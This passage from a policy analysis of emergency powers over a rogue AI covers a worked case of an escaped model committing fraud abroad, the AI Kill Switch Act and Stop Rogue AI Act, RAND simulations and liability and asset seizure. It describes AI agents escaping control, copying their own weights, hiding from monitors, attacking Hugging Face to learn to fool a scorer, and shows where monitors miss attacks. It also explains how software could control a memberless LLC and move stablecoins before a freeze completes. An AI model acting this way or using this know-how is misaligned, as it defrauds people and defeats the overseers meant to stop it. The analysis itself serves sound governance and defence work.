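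In the worked case, the developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to report the incident to California, even though it has lost control of the model on three continents. Under the state's definition, stolen weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, and nobody has been hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the frauds have cost $60 million. The developer would have to report if the model had deceived it to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but whether this happened is arguable.

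The office that receives the report cannot shut anything down, but a prompt report could still save the federal government weeks of looking for the system's developer.

### The first day of the worked case

Suppose the developer calls the FBI this morning to say its model is running on servers in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil. American officials could do the following before the end of the day.

| Who | What they could order | Where the power stops |
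|---|---|---|
| FBI and Justice Department | With a judge's approval, searches and a hold on the Wyoming company's accounts; questioning of the nominee | No authority over the foreign servers |
| Treasury, under the president's emergency economic powers | A freeze by American banks and, if it is American, the stablecoin's issuer | Needs a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property |
| Commerce Department | A licence requirement for the developer's models | The escaped copies do not use the developer's service |
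| CISA | Directives to civilian federal agencies; warnings and help for everyone else | Cannot order a private company to act |
| President, under section 706 | Nothing, without a war or a threat of war | Covers communication facilities within American jurisdiction |
| President, under the Defense Production Act | Priority for the government's orders for computing or expert help | Compels supply and does little to stop an activity |

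The FBI would probably act first, because fraud on this scale is an ordinary crime and the Bureau doesn't need to prove that an AI committed it. The Treasury would have a weaker legal basis for acting, because the account holder is an American company. It would have to find a foreign interest, perhaps in wages owed to contractors abroad, and argue that an American model became a foreign threat once its copies ran overseas. Both arguments are plausible but would invite a lawsuit.

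At best, then, American officials might freeze all $40 million, but the copies of the AI would keep running for as long as their rent was paid. A sanctions order could forbid a host in Dublin to serve the AI if the host were a branch of an American company. But large companies usually run their foreign data centres through separate local subsidiaries, which American sanctions often do not bind directly.

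A hold on the bank accounts is the easiest step because it takes only one judge and one bank. It is also the step most likely to go wrong, because on its own it would warn the AI. Somebody would have to tell the FBI to wait until the issuer and the three foreign governments were ready, while more people were defrauded. The coordination group could recommend a delay, but it does not outrank the Attorney General. A dispute over the delay would go to the National Security Council and, if its members disagreed, to the president.

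### Rehearsing the decision

The research organisation RAND has simulated such a meeting. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe a two-hour exercise that they ran four times from the spring of 2025. Players acted as members of the council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

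In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories.

The players disagreed mainly about who was behind the attack, and their answers led to incompatible plans. Those who suspected China saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the response would require a broad coalition, ideally including China. If it was a rogue AI, players wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, which would be very difficult to get while mobilising against China. Some measures made sense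 whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

Players also disagreed about the public's role, and the two groups that discussed it reached no consensus. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the response.

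In all four sessions, players wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to switch off some without switching off all, and they would have needed the cooperation of manufacturers, some of them foreign. They also lacked a quick way to analyse an AI model, backups for critical infrastructure, a private channel to Beijing and a response plan. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

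The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what they would do. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. One session had only one official among its 12 players. In the scenario, players also learned the culprit's identity after a week, sooner than Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it.

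The law hardly figures in the results. Smith and colleagues identified seven key issues, and none was whether the president had the authority to do what the players recommended. RAND invited current officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, but its list does not mention the departments of Justice or Homeland Security. Those two departments lead the response to a cyberattack under the 2016 directive, and their lawyers might have raised the question of authority early.

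Researchers had already called for better preparation. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) assessed how well the federal government could detect and respond to three threats: a model that escapes human control, a foreign actor who steals a model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Two years later, the government faced a milder threat similar to the third, a reported jailbreak with cyber uses, and improvised a response with an export letter.

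*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), another RAND study, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare ways to contain a model quickly, and that governments consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and improve the tracking of computing resources.

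OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its agents' run continue supports the advice on escalation particularly well. Tracking computing resources might help even more in the worked case, but cloud companies would have to know far more about their customers, most of whom are doing nothing wrong.

### The European Union, China and Britain

The European Union has a regulator with direct authority over the developers of general-purpose AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose models pose systemic risks must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the escape of a model's weights, even if the model itself copied them out. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If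 the developer in the worked case sold its model in Europe and had signed the Code, it would have to report the escape to the AI Office even though nobody had died.

The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger and clearer than those of any American department, but they apply to the developer. A recall takes a product off the market, so it would not stop the copy on the Irish server, which nobody is selling. To switch off that server, the Commission would need the Irish authorities or the host.

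China's national emergency system already settles much of the chain of command. The Emergency Response Law sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. It grades most of them on a four-level scale, and higher tiers of government take charge of more serious events. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities restrict network traffic in a particular area during a major public security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet.

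In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for risk warning and emergency response systems for AI. Officials would have to work out how to classify a rogue AI under China's existing emergency scheme, because fraud looks like a public security matter and a disabled power station looks like an accident. Once they had done so, they could probably act faster than their American counterparts, but it is much less clear who could tell them that they had shut down the wrong system.

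Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the most flexible of these laws, and no government has ever used its emergency powers. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, ministers can make regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament. They can use these regulations to requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation, presumably including a server in London.

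The Act also has unusually firm limits. The regulations must be necessary and proportionate, and ministers can use them only where existing law might be too slow or ineffective. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. A rogue AI that was disabling hospitals would probably meet the Act's test, but one that had stolen $60 million from people in many countries almost certainly would not, and the British police would have to treat the theft as fraud.

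## What would a legal power to order a shutdown add?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or switch off its AI model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Secretary would act through CISA, which now mostly advises private companies.

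### What the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system or a product containing one, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects the bill to cover the leading developers and the first companies to build on their models, but not the ordinary businesses that use them.

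The revenue test could exclude the models that matter most. Read literally, it counts last year's revenue from the system itself, so a developer's newest model might not be covered until the year after its release, and an unreleased model would not be covered at all. The Secretary could probably close this gap, because the bill requires new definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. But the bill's reach would then depend heavily on one official. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, objects to this discretion and to using revenue and computing power as measures of danger.

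Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it, which is slow for an emergency. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so under this rule it could have waited until 4 August to report the attack.

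### Triggers, orders and review

The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. None of the four triggers counts if it occurs during red-teaming (controlled tests in which people attack a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing. The table applies the triggers to the worked case, assuming that the developer is large enough to be covered.

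| Trigger in the bill | Does the worked case meet it? |
|---|---|
| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down | Probably not. The developer's instructions do not reach the copies, so there is nothing to sabotage |
| Unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | No. Nobody has died, and the losses are $60 million |
| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Perhaps, if it hid its escape from the developer's monitors. Hiding from a bank behind a nominee probably does not count |
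| Loss of control: the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Almost certainly. Nobody intended the frauds |

The loss-of-control trigger is by far the broadest, because it requires no minimum harm. The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. The last would fit the worked case if the AI copied itself out, but not if a thief took the weights. Since these are only examples, lesser faults might qualify too. Operator's unwanted purchase arguably would, even though it is only a Deviation on the *Playbook*'s scale.

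An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The bill describes several measures short of a shutdown:

- slowing the model or reducing its computing power;
- restricting users' access;
- disabling one capability;
- suspending the system for a time;
- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary must consider including these steps in the rules for companies, and must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but does not have to adopt the steps.

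A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, for example by audit or on-site inspection. This would be better than relying on the company's own assurance. In July, OpenAI overlooked a version of its model for six days, and an outside inspector might have found it sooner.

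The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. After a hearing, the Secretary can fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from a system that brings in $500 million a year.

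### What the order would do in the worked case

The Secretary could therefore issue an order in the worked case, but only to the developer. The hosts in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil rent out machines rather than sell access to the model, so the bill would not cover them even if they were American. A full shutdown by the developer would leave all three copies running, as would another export letter.

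Ordering the developer to shut down its own copies would also be hard to defend as proportionate, unless officials had reason to fear that those copies would misbehave too. They might have reason, because the escaped copies began as the same model. An order to disable the model's ability to run code or make payments could be sensible while engineers looked for the cause.

The duties that come with an order might help more than the shutdown itself. With the preserved weights, the Irish police could check whether a seized server held the same model. CISA could also subpoena the developer's records and investigate abroad where the applicable law allowed. But the duty to notify users is a problem, because a notice sent to every customer would probably also reach the rogue AI before anyone had frozen its money.

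A power to shut down data centres would target the copies more directly. According to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, the British MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May that would let the government turn off data centres as well as AI models in a dire emergency. This could stop a copy running on a British server, whoever had developed the model. But if officials could not find the right machine, they might have to shut down the whole building, cutting off every other customer.

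In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed advanced chips that stop working without a valid licence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in all advanced chips. The technology would not affect chips already in use without it.

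### The Stop Rogue AI Act and the state of Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act deals mainly with finding the agents, a step that comes before shutting them down. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, made the bill public on 3 September. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, including tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

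The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes standards that would help an organisation keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its systems, verify who built and runs each one, monitor them and revoke their access at any time. The network's owner would stop an agent, and no official would gain the power to order the owner to do so. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Gottheimer compares the idea to licence plates and driving licences. A rogue AI would not seek such identification, but it would be easier to spot if nearly every lawful agent had it.

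In the worked case, this might help the bank or a company that the AI was defrauding, if either followed the standards. It would help the hosts less, because a cloud company does not normally inspect what its customers run on rented machines. The two bills are better seen as complements, since one gives network owners a way to notice an agent and the other gives the government a way to make a developer act.

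Neither bill had become law by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who had just won the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, wanted it passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

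After that, the bill's prospects in the House are fairly good. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that Moran co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supported requiring developers to keep a kill switch in October. But the president would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. On 14 September Trump argued that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

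### The case for a government power

Supporters argue that the public should not have to trust a company's claim that it can stop its own system. In Computer Weekly, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit organisation, points out that no law currently guarantees this ability. A company also has reasons to delay a shutdown. It loses revenue or research time when it stops a model, while others may bear much of the harm if the model keeps running, as they did when OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

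An opinion column in The Progressive makes the argument from timing: Congress cannot spend weeks debating a new power once a crisis has begun.

The export letter to Anthropic in June is perhaps the best argument for the bill. Trump is right that the government can already get a model switched off, at least when the company cooperates. But it did so under an export law, without publishing its reasons and with little prospect of court review. The bill would require a finding of a specific kind of incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the order in an appeals court. However, it would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another such letter, so an administration that wanted to avoid these conditions could use export law again.

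A power to order a shutdown would be most useful against a developer that refused to stop. The 2026 incidents include no clear example of a developer refusing after recognising the danger. Usually, nobody had recognised it. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a letter in which ten House members complained that OpenAI had been unaware of the Hugging Face compromise for a week. During that week, the Secretary would have had no reason to order a shutdown.

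### Objections to the bill

Even a model that never leaves its developer runs on many machines at once, so shutting it down takes more than turning off one of them. The developer would also have to carry out the order, because Homeland Security would get no direct access to a company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company and supports the bill in principle, told Computer Weekly that it would control providers but not criminals, who can run open or foreign models. He adds that stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as gaining a foothold in someone else's network. These are good reasons not to expect much from the bill in the worked case, but they don't count against using it where the developer still holds the model.

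Political abuse is a more serious worry. The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security at will, and the broadest trigger requires no harm. An administration that disliked a company could probably find an unintended goal in the logs of any widely used model, then suspend the model just before a rival's launch or an election. A court might eventually cancel the order, but the company might have lost customers by then. Under the bill, non-public information that companies submit is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which protects trade secrets but makes a pretext harder to expose.

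An administration could gain a lot just by threatening a shutdown, as Anthropic's security commitments in June suggest. CyberScoop predicts that foreign governments will hesitate to run American agents that Washington can have switched off. They already have that reason to hesitate, because the June letter cut off every foreign customer without the bill's authority.

A shutdown could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. A hospital might use the model to summarise patients' records, and a small firm might run its whole customer service on it. CyberScoop calls the required capability a deliberate vulnerability in systems that banks, power grids and water companies will come to depend on. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw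 in it the next year.

The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks, because the chip gave the government a new way into private devices, whereas the companies that host these models can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in June. But an attacker might forge a shutdown order or steal the means of carrying one out, which is why Marlin regards strong authentication as essential. If a hospital's backup is an earlier version of the same model, it may have the same fault, so a different supplier's model or a paper procedure would be safer.

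The bill could also encourage companies to hide incidents, since reporting one gives the Secretary grounds for an order against the company. A company might be tempted to decide that a strange episode was not really a loss of control, or that it happened during a test. Anadolu Agency and Broadband Breakfast both point out that the attack on Hugging Face might itself fall outside the bill because it began in an evaluation. Government lawyers could argue that breaking into another company is not part of any structured test, but the bill does not define "structured testing" or specify when a test that has spilled onto the internet stops being one.

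The fines for failing to report do encourage disclosure, and the Secretary must take voluntary disclosure into account when setting them. Another House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create an investigations board whose findings could not make anyone civilly or criminally liable, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Engineers might then speak more freely. But the board would be part of CISA, which could shut down the engineers' product if both bills passed.

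CISA would also need people who understand these systems well enough to verify a shutdown. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer urges Congress to make sure the agency has enough staff, technology and money for the defensive work it already does.

### Limits on emergency power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has proposed limits on emergency powers over AI, mainly those of state governors. It accepts that governors may occasionally need such powers but wants legislatures to set the rules before anyone is tempted to abuse them. It proposes four limits in three numbered items, the third of which covers both duration and scope.

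Cato's evidence comes from the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky, Ohio and other states passed limits of their own. Cato argues that these reforms were needlessly partisan because they came only after governors had used the powers. These cases are good evidence that open-ended powers can outlast the consent of the public and the legislature, but they are much less useful for judging whether a strict time limit is safe when the danger is software that may still be running.

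Cato wants an objective trigger for emergency powers, based on verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The Kill Switch Act partly meets this standard. Outsiders can count ten deaths, and accountants can assess the $100 million threshold, though they may disagree. But whether a system pursued an unintended goal is a matter of interpretation, and the two officials whom the Secretary must consult are political appointees. Requiring a short written finding from independent engineers would improve the bill and add little burden, even if the finding arrived a day or two after an urgent order.

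**Legislative approval.** Cato suggests that a declaration should lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days. Under the bill, Congress would receive a report, with no deadline, and would not vote. This approach has some merit, because Congress often fails to agree within two weeks, and a deadlock could put a dangerous model back into service. Approval by a court or an independent panel might be a better check on an order against a single company.

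**A fixed duration.** The bill also fails this test, because its orders have no expiry date. A company can ask for reconsideration only in the first 48 hours, when it may not yet know what went wrong, and the bill has no procedure for lifting an order once the company has fixed the fault. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier within 18 days. An order that expired after two or three weeks, unless the Secretary renewed it on new evidence, would allow for such repairs.

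Cato would keep the scope narrow by ruling out the most sweeping tools, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws. The bill does well by this standard, because an order applies to one company and must be proportionate to one incident. But its list of possible measures is open-ended, so a Secretary might try to attach demands that have little to do with stopping the system.

### Automatic shutdown by companies

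Even a well-drafted order would be too slow for some incidents, so quick action has to come from the company's own systems. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its agents. A government order would have come even later, because CISA would first have had to learn of the alert and consult two departments.

Most of these systems pair a monitor with a way to stop the agent. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts the staff who apply the company's 30-minute rule for pausing activity. Axios reports that OpenAI is working towards fully autonomous shutdowns for severe problems. Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitors detect sabotage. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt one request, one agent or a customer's entire account by blocking the credentials agents need. That could work well inside a company's own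 systems, but an AI with its own wallet and servers may not need those credentials.

The monitors still miss a lot. In a trial that Axios describes, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results do not predict how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour. But they do suggest that an automatic shutdown would often fail to start when needed.

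False alarms limit which shutdowns can safely be automatic. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, or 100 a day. Stopping only those sessions would annoy 100 users, but stopping the whole model each time would make it useless to a hospital. Automatic shutdown therefore makes sense for a single agent at a low threshold of suspicion, but for a whole model only at a very high one.

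Companies are well placed to set the low threshold because they know their systems best and suffer much of the harm from stopping a session by mistake. They should not make the final decision on when to stop a whole model, because a late shutdown may harm strangers and a needless one may harm customers. Bhargava observes that under the bill the government decides when and how to intervene, but the bill does not settle when a company's own system should intervene automatically. CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days, and these could be a starting point.

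It would be better for a regulator to set minimum conditions for a shutdown, after hearing from hospitals and other heavy users, and to require regular independent tests for missed attacks and false alarms. Unauthorised copying of the model's weights would be an obvious condition. Companies could choose to stop sooner, but someone outside the product team should approve the restart. The regulator could publish the conditions but should keep the detection methods secret, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so largely to learn how to fool a scorer.

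## Who answers for an AI that earns and spends, and can its assets be seized?

Shutting down the AI in the worked case would not repay its victims, who have lost $60 million, or settle who owns the $40 million it controls. No court can order the AI to pay, because present law treats an AI as a thing. The victims have to either find a person or company that is liable for what it did or try to recover the $40 million directly, which is probably the better option here.

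### Finding someone to sue

In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor trace the idea of a legal person to ancient Rome, where *persona* first meant an actor's mask and later the roles people play in legal dealings. Companies came to hold many of the same roles through their managers and employees. Novelli and colleagues doubt that courts will grant AI systems legal personhood unless legislators do so first, and they find European Union law particularly resistant.

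A lawsuit over an AI's acts is therefore always against someone other than the AI. At a discussion in Washington reported by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." It is often simple to identify whom to sue. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

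Deciding who answers for an AI is much harder when nobody chose to put it to work. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call connecting an AI's act to a human principal "thin" identification, and compare it with the identity checks that banks make on customers. They expect it to be difficult because AIs can copy themselves, merge and disappear, and several companies' models may contribute to one act. Victims who find the right company must still show why it should pay.

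The victims' most natural claim against the developer is negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss that the law recognises. A record like OpenAI's for 27 June, when staff looked into an alert and let the run continue, would help to prove carelessness. The duty would be harder to prove, because these victims lost only money, and American courts usually don't let strangers sue over carelessness that cost them money but caused no injury or property damage. If a thief took the weights, the developer would also argue that the thief caused the losses.

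Product liability can require a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. An EU directive that covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 expressly includes software. However, it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for stolen savings. It also exempts a manufacturer that never put the product on the market, so the developer of a model that escaped before its release might owe nothing.

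Agency law makes a principal answer for what an agent does with the principal's authority. American law generally treats an AI agent, like other computer programs, as a tool of whoever uses it rather than as an agent in this sense. That works well when a shop's software orders too many chairs, because the shop has to pay for them even if no employee saw the order. But nobody gave the rogue AI any authority, so its developer could disown its contracts. The Wyoming company could not disown them as easily, because contractors who reasonably believed that the nominee spoke for the company could claim their wages from it, whoever was writing the nominee's instructions.

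Fraud and most other serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which the law attributes only to people and, through them, to companies. The panellists in Washington warned against assuming that a developer intended a crime because its agent did something unlawful, though some statutes punish recklessness. The nominee is easier to prosecute. If he knowingly lied to the bank about who controlled the company, he committed a crime, and prosecutors would not need to prove that he knew he was working for software.

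Sometimes there is nobody worth suing. The person who started the agent may have died, as soniafpearson points out, or may live in North Korea. A shell company may be easy to trace but have no money. Several people may have altered the model since its developer trained it, and each can blame the others. Soniafpearson also cites the economist Steven Shavell's "judgment-proof problem", in which the threat of damages deters someone only up to the value of what a court could take. The AI in the worked case has $40 million, so it has no financial reason to care whether its frauds cost $60 million or $600 million.

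The Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance, which could pay victims even when no principal can be found. It would be hard to price, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weakness. One flaw could then produce claims against every insurer at once.

### Who owns what the AI has gathered

The AI can move the $40 million, but it owns none of it. Who does own it depends on how the AI got it.

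Victims of fraud can generally reclaim their money as long as they can trace it. They lose that right once the money reaches someone who gave value for it in good faith, such as a contractor who did a week's work and had no idea where the pay came from. Tracing gets harder when funds mix. Suppose the AI puts $6 million of stolen money and $2 million of honest earnings into one wallet and spends half. A court must then decide whose money it spent, and courts use several rules that give different answers.

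It is unclear who owns the money an AI earns honestly. Suppose a customer pays the AI $10,000 for software and is happy with it. There may be no contract, because the seller had no legal capacity to make one, but the customer isn't asking for a refund. The developer could claim the payment as the product of its property. It probably wouldn't, because claiming the AI's earnings would make it harder to deny responsibility for the AI's frauds. If nobody claims the money, a state government might eventually take it as abandoned property.

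The $15 million in the Wyoming company's accounts is easier to seize because the company is a legal person and owns the accounts, subject to the victims' claims. Victims can sue the company, deliver the papers to the registered agent that Wyoming requires every company to have, and ask a judge to appoint a receiver to take control of the accounts. They don't need to prove that an AI was involved. But they might struggle to learn who was behind the company, because Wyoming does not require companies to list their members in public filings, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a duty to report their real owners.

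### A company with no human members

The nominee is the weakest part of the AI's arrangements, because the police can question him and he can run off with the money. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software may not need a nominee. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he observed that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account, and proposed a limited liability company (LLC) with no members as a useful legal form for it. An LLC is a flexible kind of American company whose members write most of its rules.

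The technique works roughly as follows:

1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. That member adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The member transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The member resigns, and the company carries on with no members.

The software controls a legal person without becoming one, which is nearly as useful for owning property and making contracts. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2016) argued that this was already possible because an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's output.

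Critics reply that the statutes do not permit an LLC without members. Many states have based their laws on a model act that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member, but Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Another objection is that some human must keep the authority to amend the agreement. Bayern (2019) answers that this authority may be a formality, since an LLC whose thousands of members can act only unanimously is hardly different from one with no members. He adds that if one state permits LLCs without members, they can probably operate in others, because states generally let a company's home state govern its internal affairs.

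The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepts that software could control a company and is alarmed by it, partly because states compete for incorporation business and have little reason to refuse any. Vermont and Wyoming have since passed new statutes. In Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern describes them as almost safe harbours for his techniques for giving software control of a company.

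Bayern may well be right about the text of the statutes, but a judge would have good reason to read them less generously if a memberless company had defrauded people of $60 million. The company would also have trouble opening a bank account, because American banks must identify a human who controls a company customer, so the AI would need a nominee again. An LLC is a poor way to hide money because it has a name, a registered agent and an address for court papers, none of which a crypto wallet has. An AI with only a wallet could not enforce its contracts in court, but it would rarely need to when renting servers by the hour.

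### Taking property without a defendant

American prosecutors can bring an in rem action, a case against property instead of its owner. In June 2025 they filed one against about $225 million in stablecoins that they had traced to investment scams. A judge can authorise seizure if there is probable cause to connect the property with a crime. Prosecutors must later show that the connection is more likely than not, but they don't have to convict anyone. They notify possible owners, who can contest the case, and if nobody does, the government usually wins and can pass the money to the victims. The AI cannot contest the case because it is not a person, but the Wyoming company could hire a lawyer to do so.

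That lawyer might have an argument. The wire fraud statute punishes "whoever" carries out a scheme to defraud, and if only software meant to deceive the victims, perhaps nobody committed the crime that supposedly produced the money. Prosecutors could answer that the nominee did, or that whoever moved the proceeds was laundering money. They would have more difficulty with money that an AI won by outwitting other software. On 16 November 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled for two brothers accused of taking $25 million in cryptocurrency in 12 seconds. *MIT Brothers Beat 'First Of Its Kind' $25M Crypto Heist Case* (Villani, 2026) reports that the government had failed to show that the brothers used lies or deception. The AI in the worked case lied to people, so the ruling would not protect its money.

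Forfeiture takes months at best, so someone has to stop the money from moving in the meantime. The issuer of a stablecoin can do this by blocking the address that holds it. A 2025 American law will require the issuers it covers to have this ability by January 2027. But blocks do not always take effect immediately. In 2025 the analysis firm AMLBot reported that Tether, the largest issuer, froze addresses in two steps, and that some holders had emptied their addresses between the two. The first step was visible on the public ledger, so an AI could watch for it constantly and move its money before the second.

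If the AI swaps its stablecoins for bitcoin or ether, the issuer can no longer freeze its funds. Investigators can follow the new coins on the public ledger until the coins reach an exchange, a company where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The exchange can freeze the account and usually knows the name of the account holder, who may be another nominee.

Some courts will issue a freezing order without knowing the defendant's name. In 2022 Singapore's High Court granted one against "persons unknown" who had stolen cryptocurrency, and ordered exchanges to disclose what they knew. In making such an order, a court assumes that there is a person to find. A judge who suspected that a program held the keys would do better to address the order to the exchange or the hosting company. The court could require a host to say who pays for a server, preserve its contents and perhaps stop serving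 the customer.

Company registers are of limited use for seizing assets. Wyoming can dissolve a company that fails to pay its annual fee or keep a registered agent, but only after giving notice. Dissolution does not freeze a bank account, and a dissolved company continues to exist while someone settles its debts.

### Tornado Cash

Economic sanctions could reach further than any of these orders, because they bind every American bank and company at once. In 2022 the Treasury tried to use them against software that nobody controlled.

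Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency has come from. Its developers published it on the Ethereum network in 2019 as a set of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain whenever a user sends them an instruction. A user deposits, for example, 100 ether in a pool with other people's deposits and receives a password. Whoever has the password can withdraw 100 ether to a new address. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match deposits with withdrawals. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove the pools, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024).

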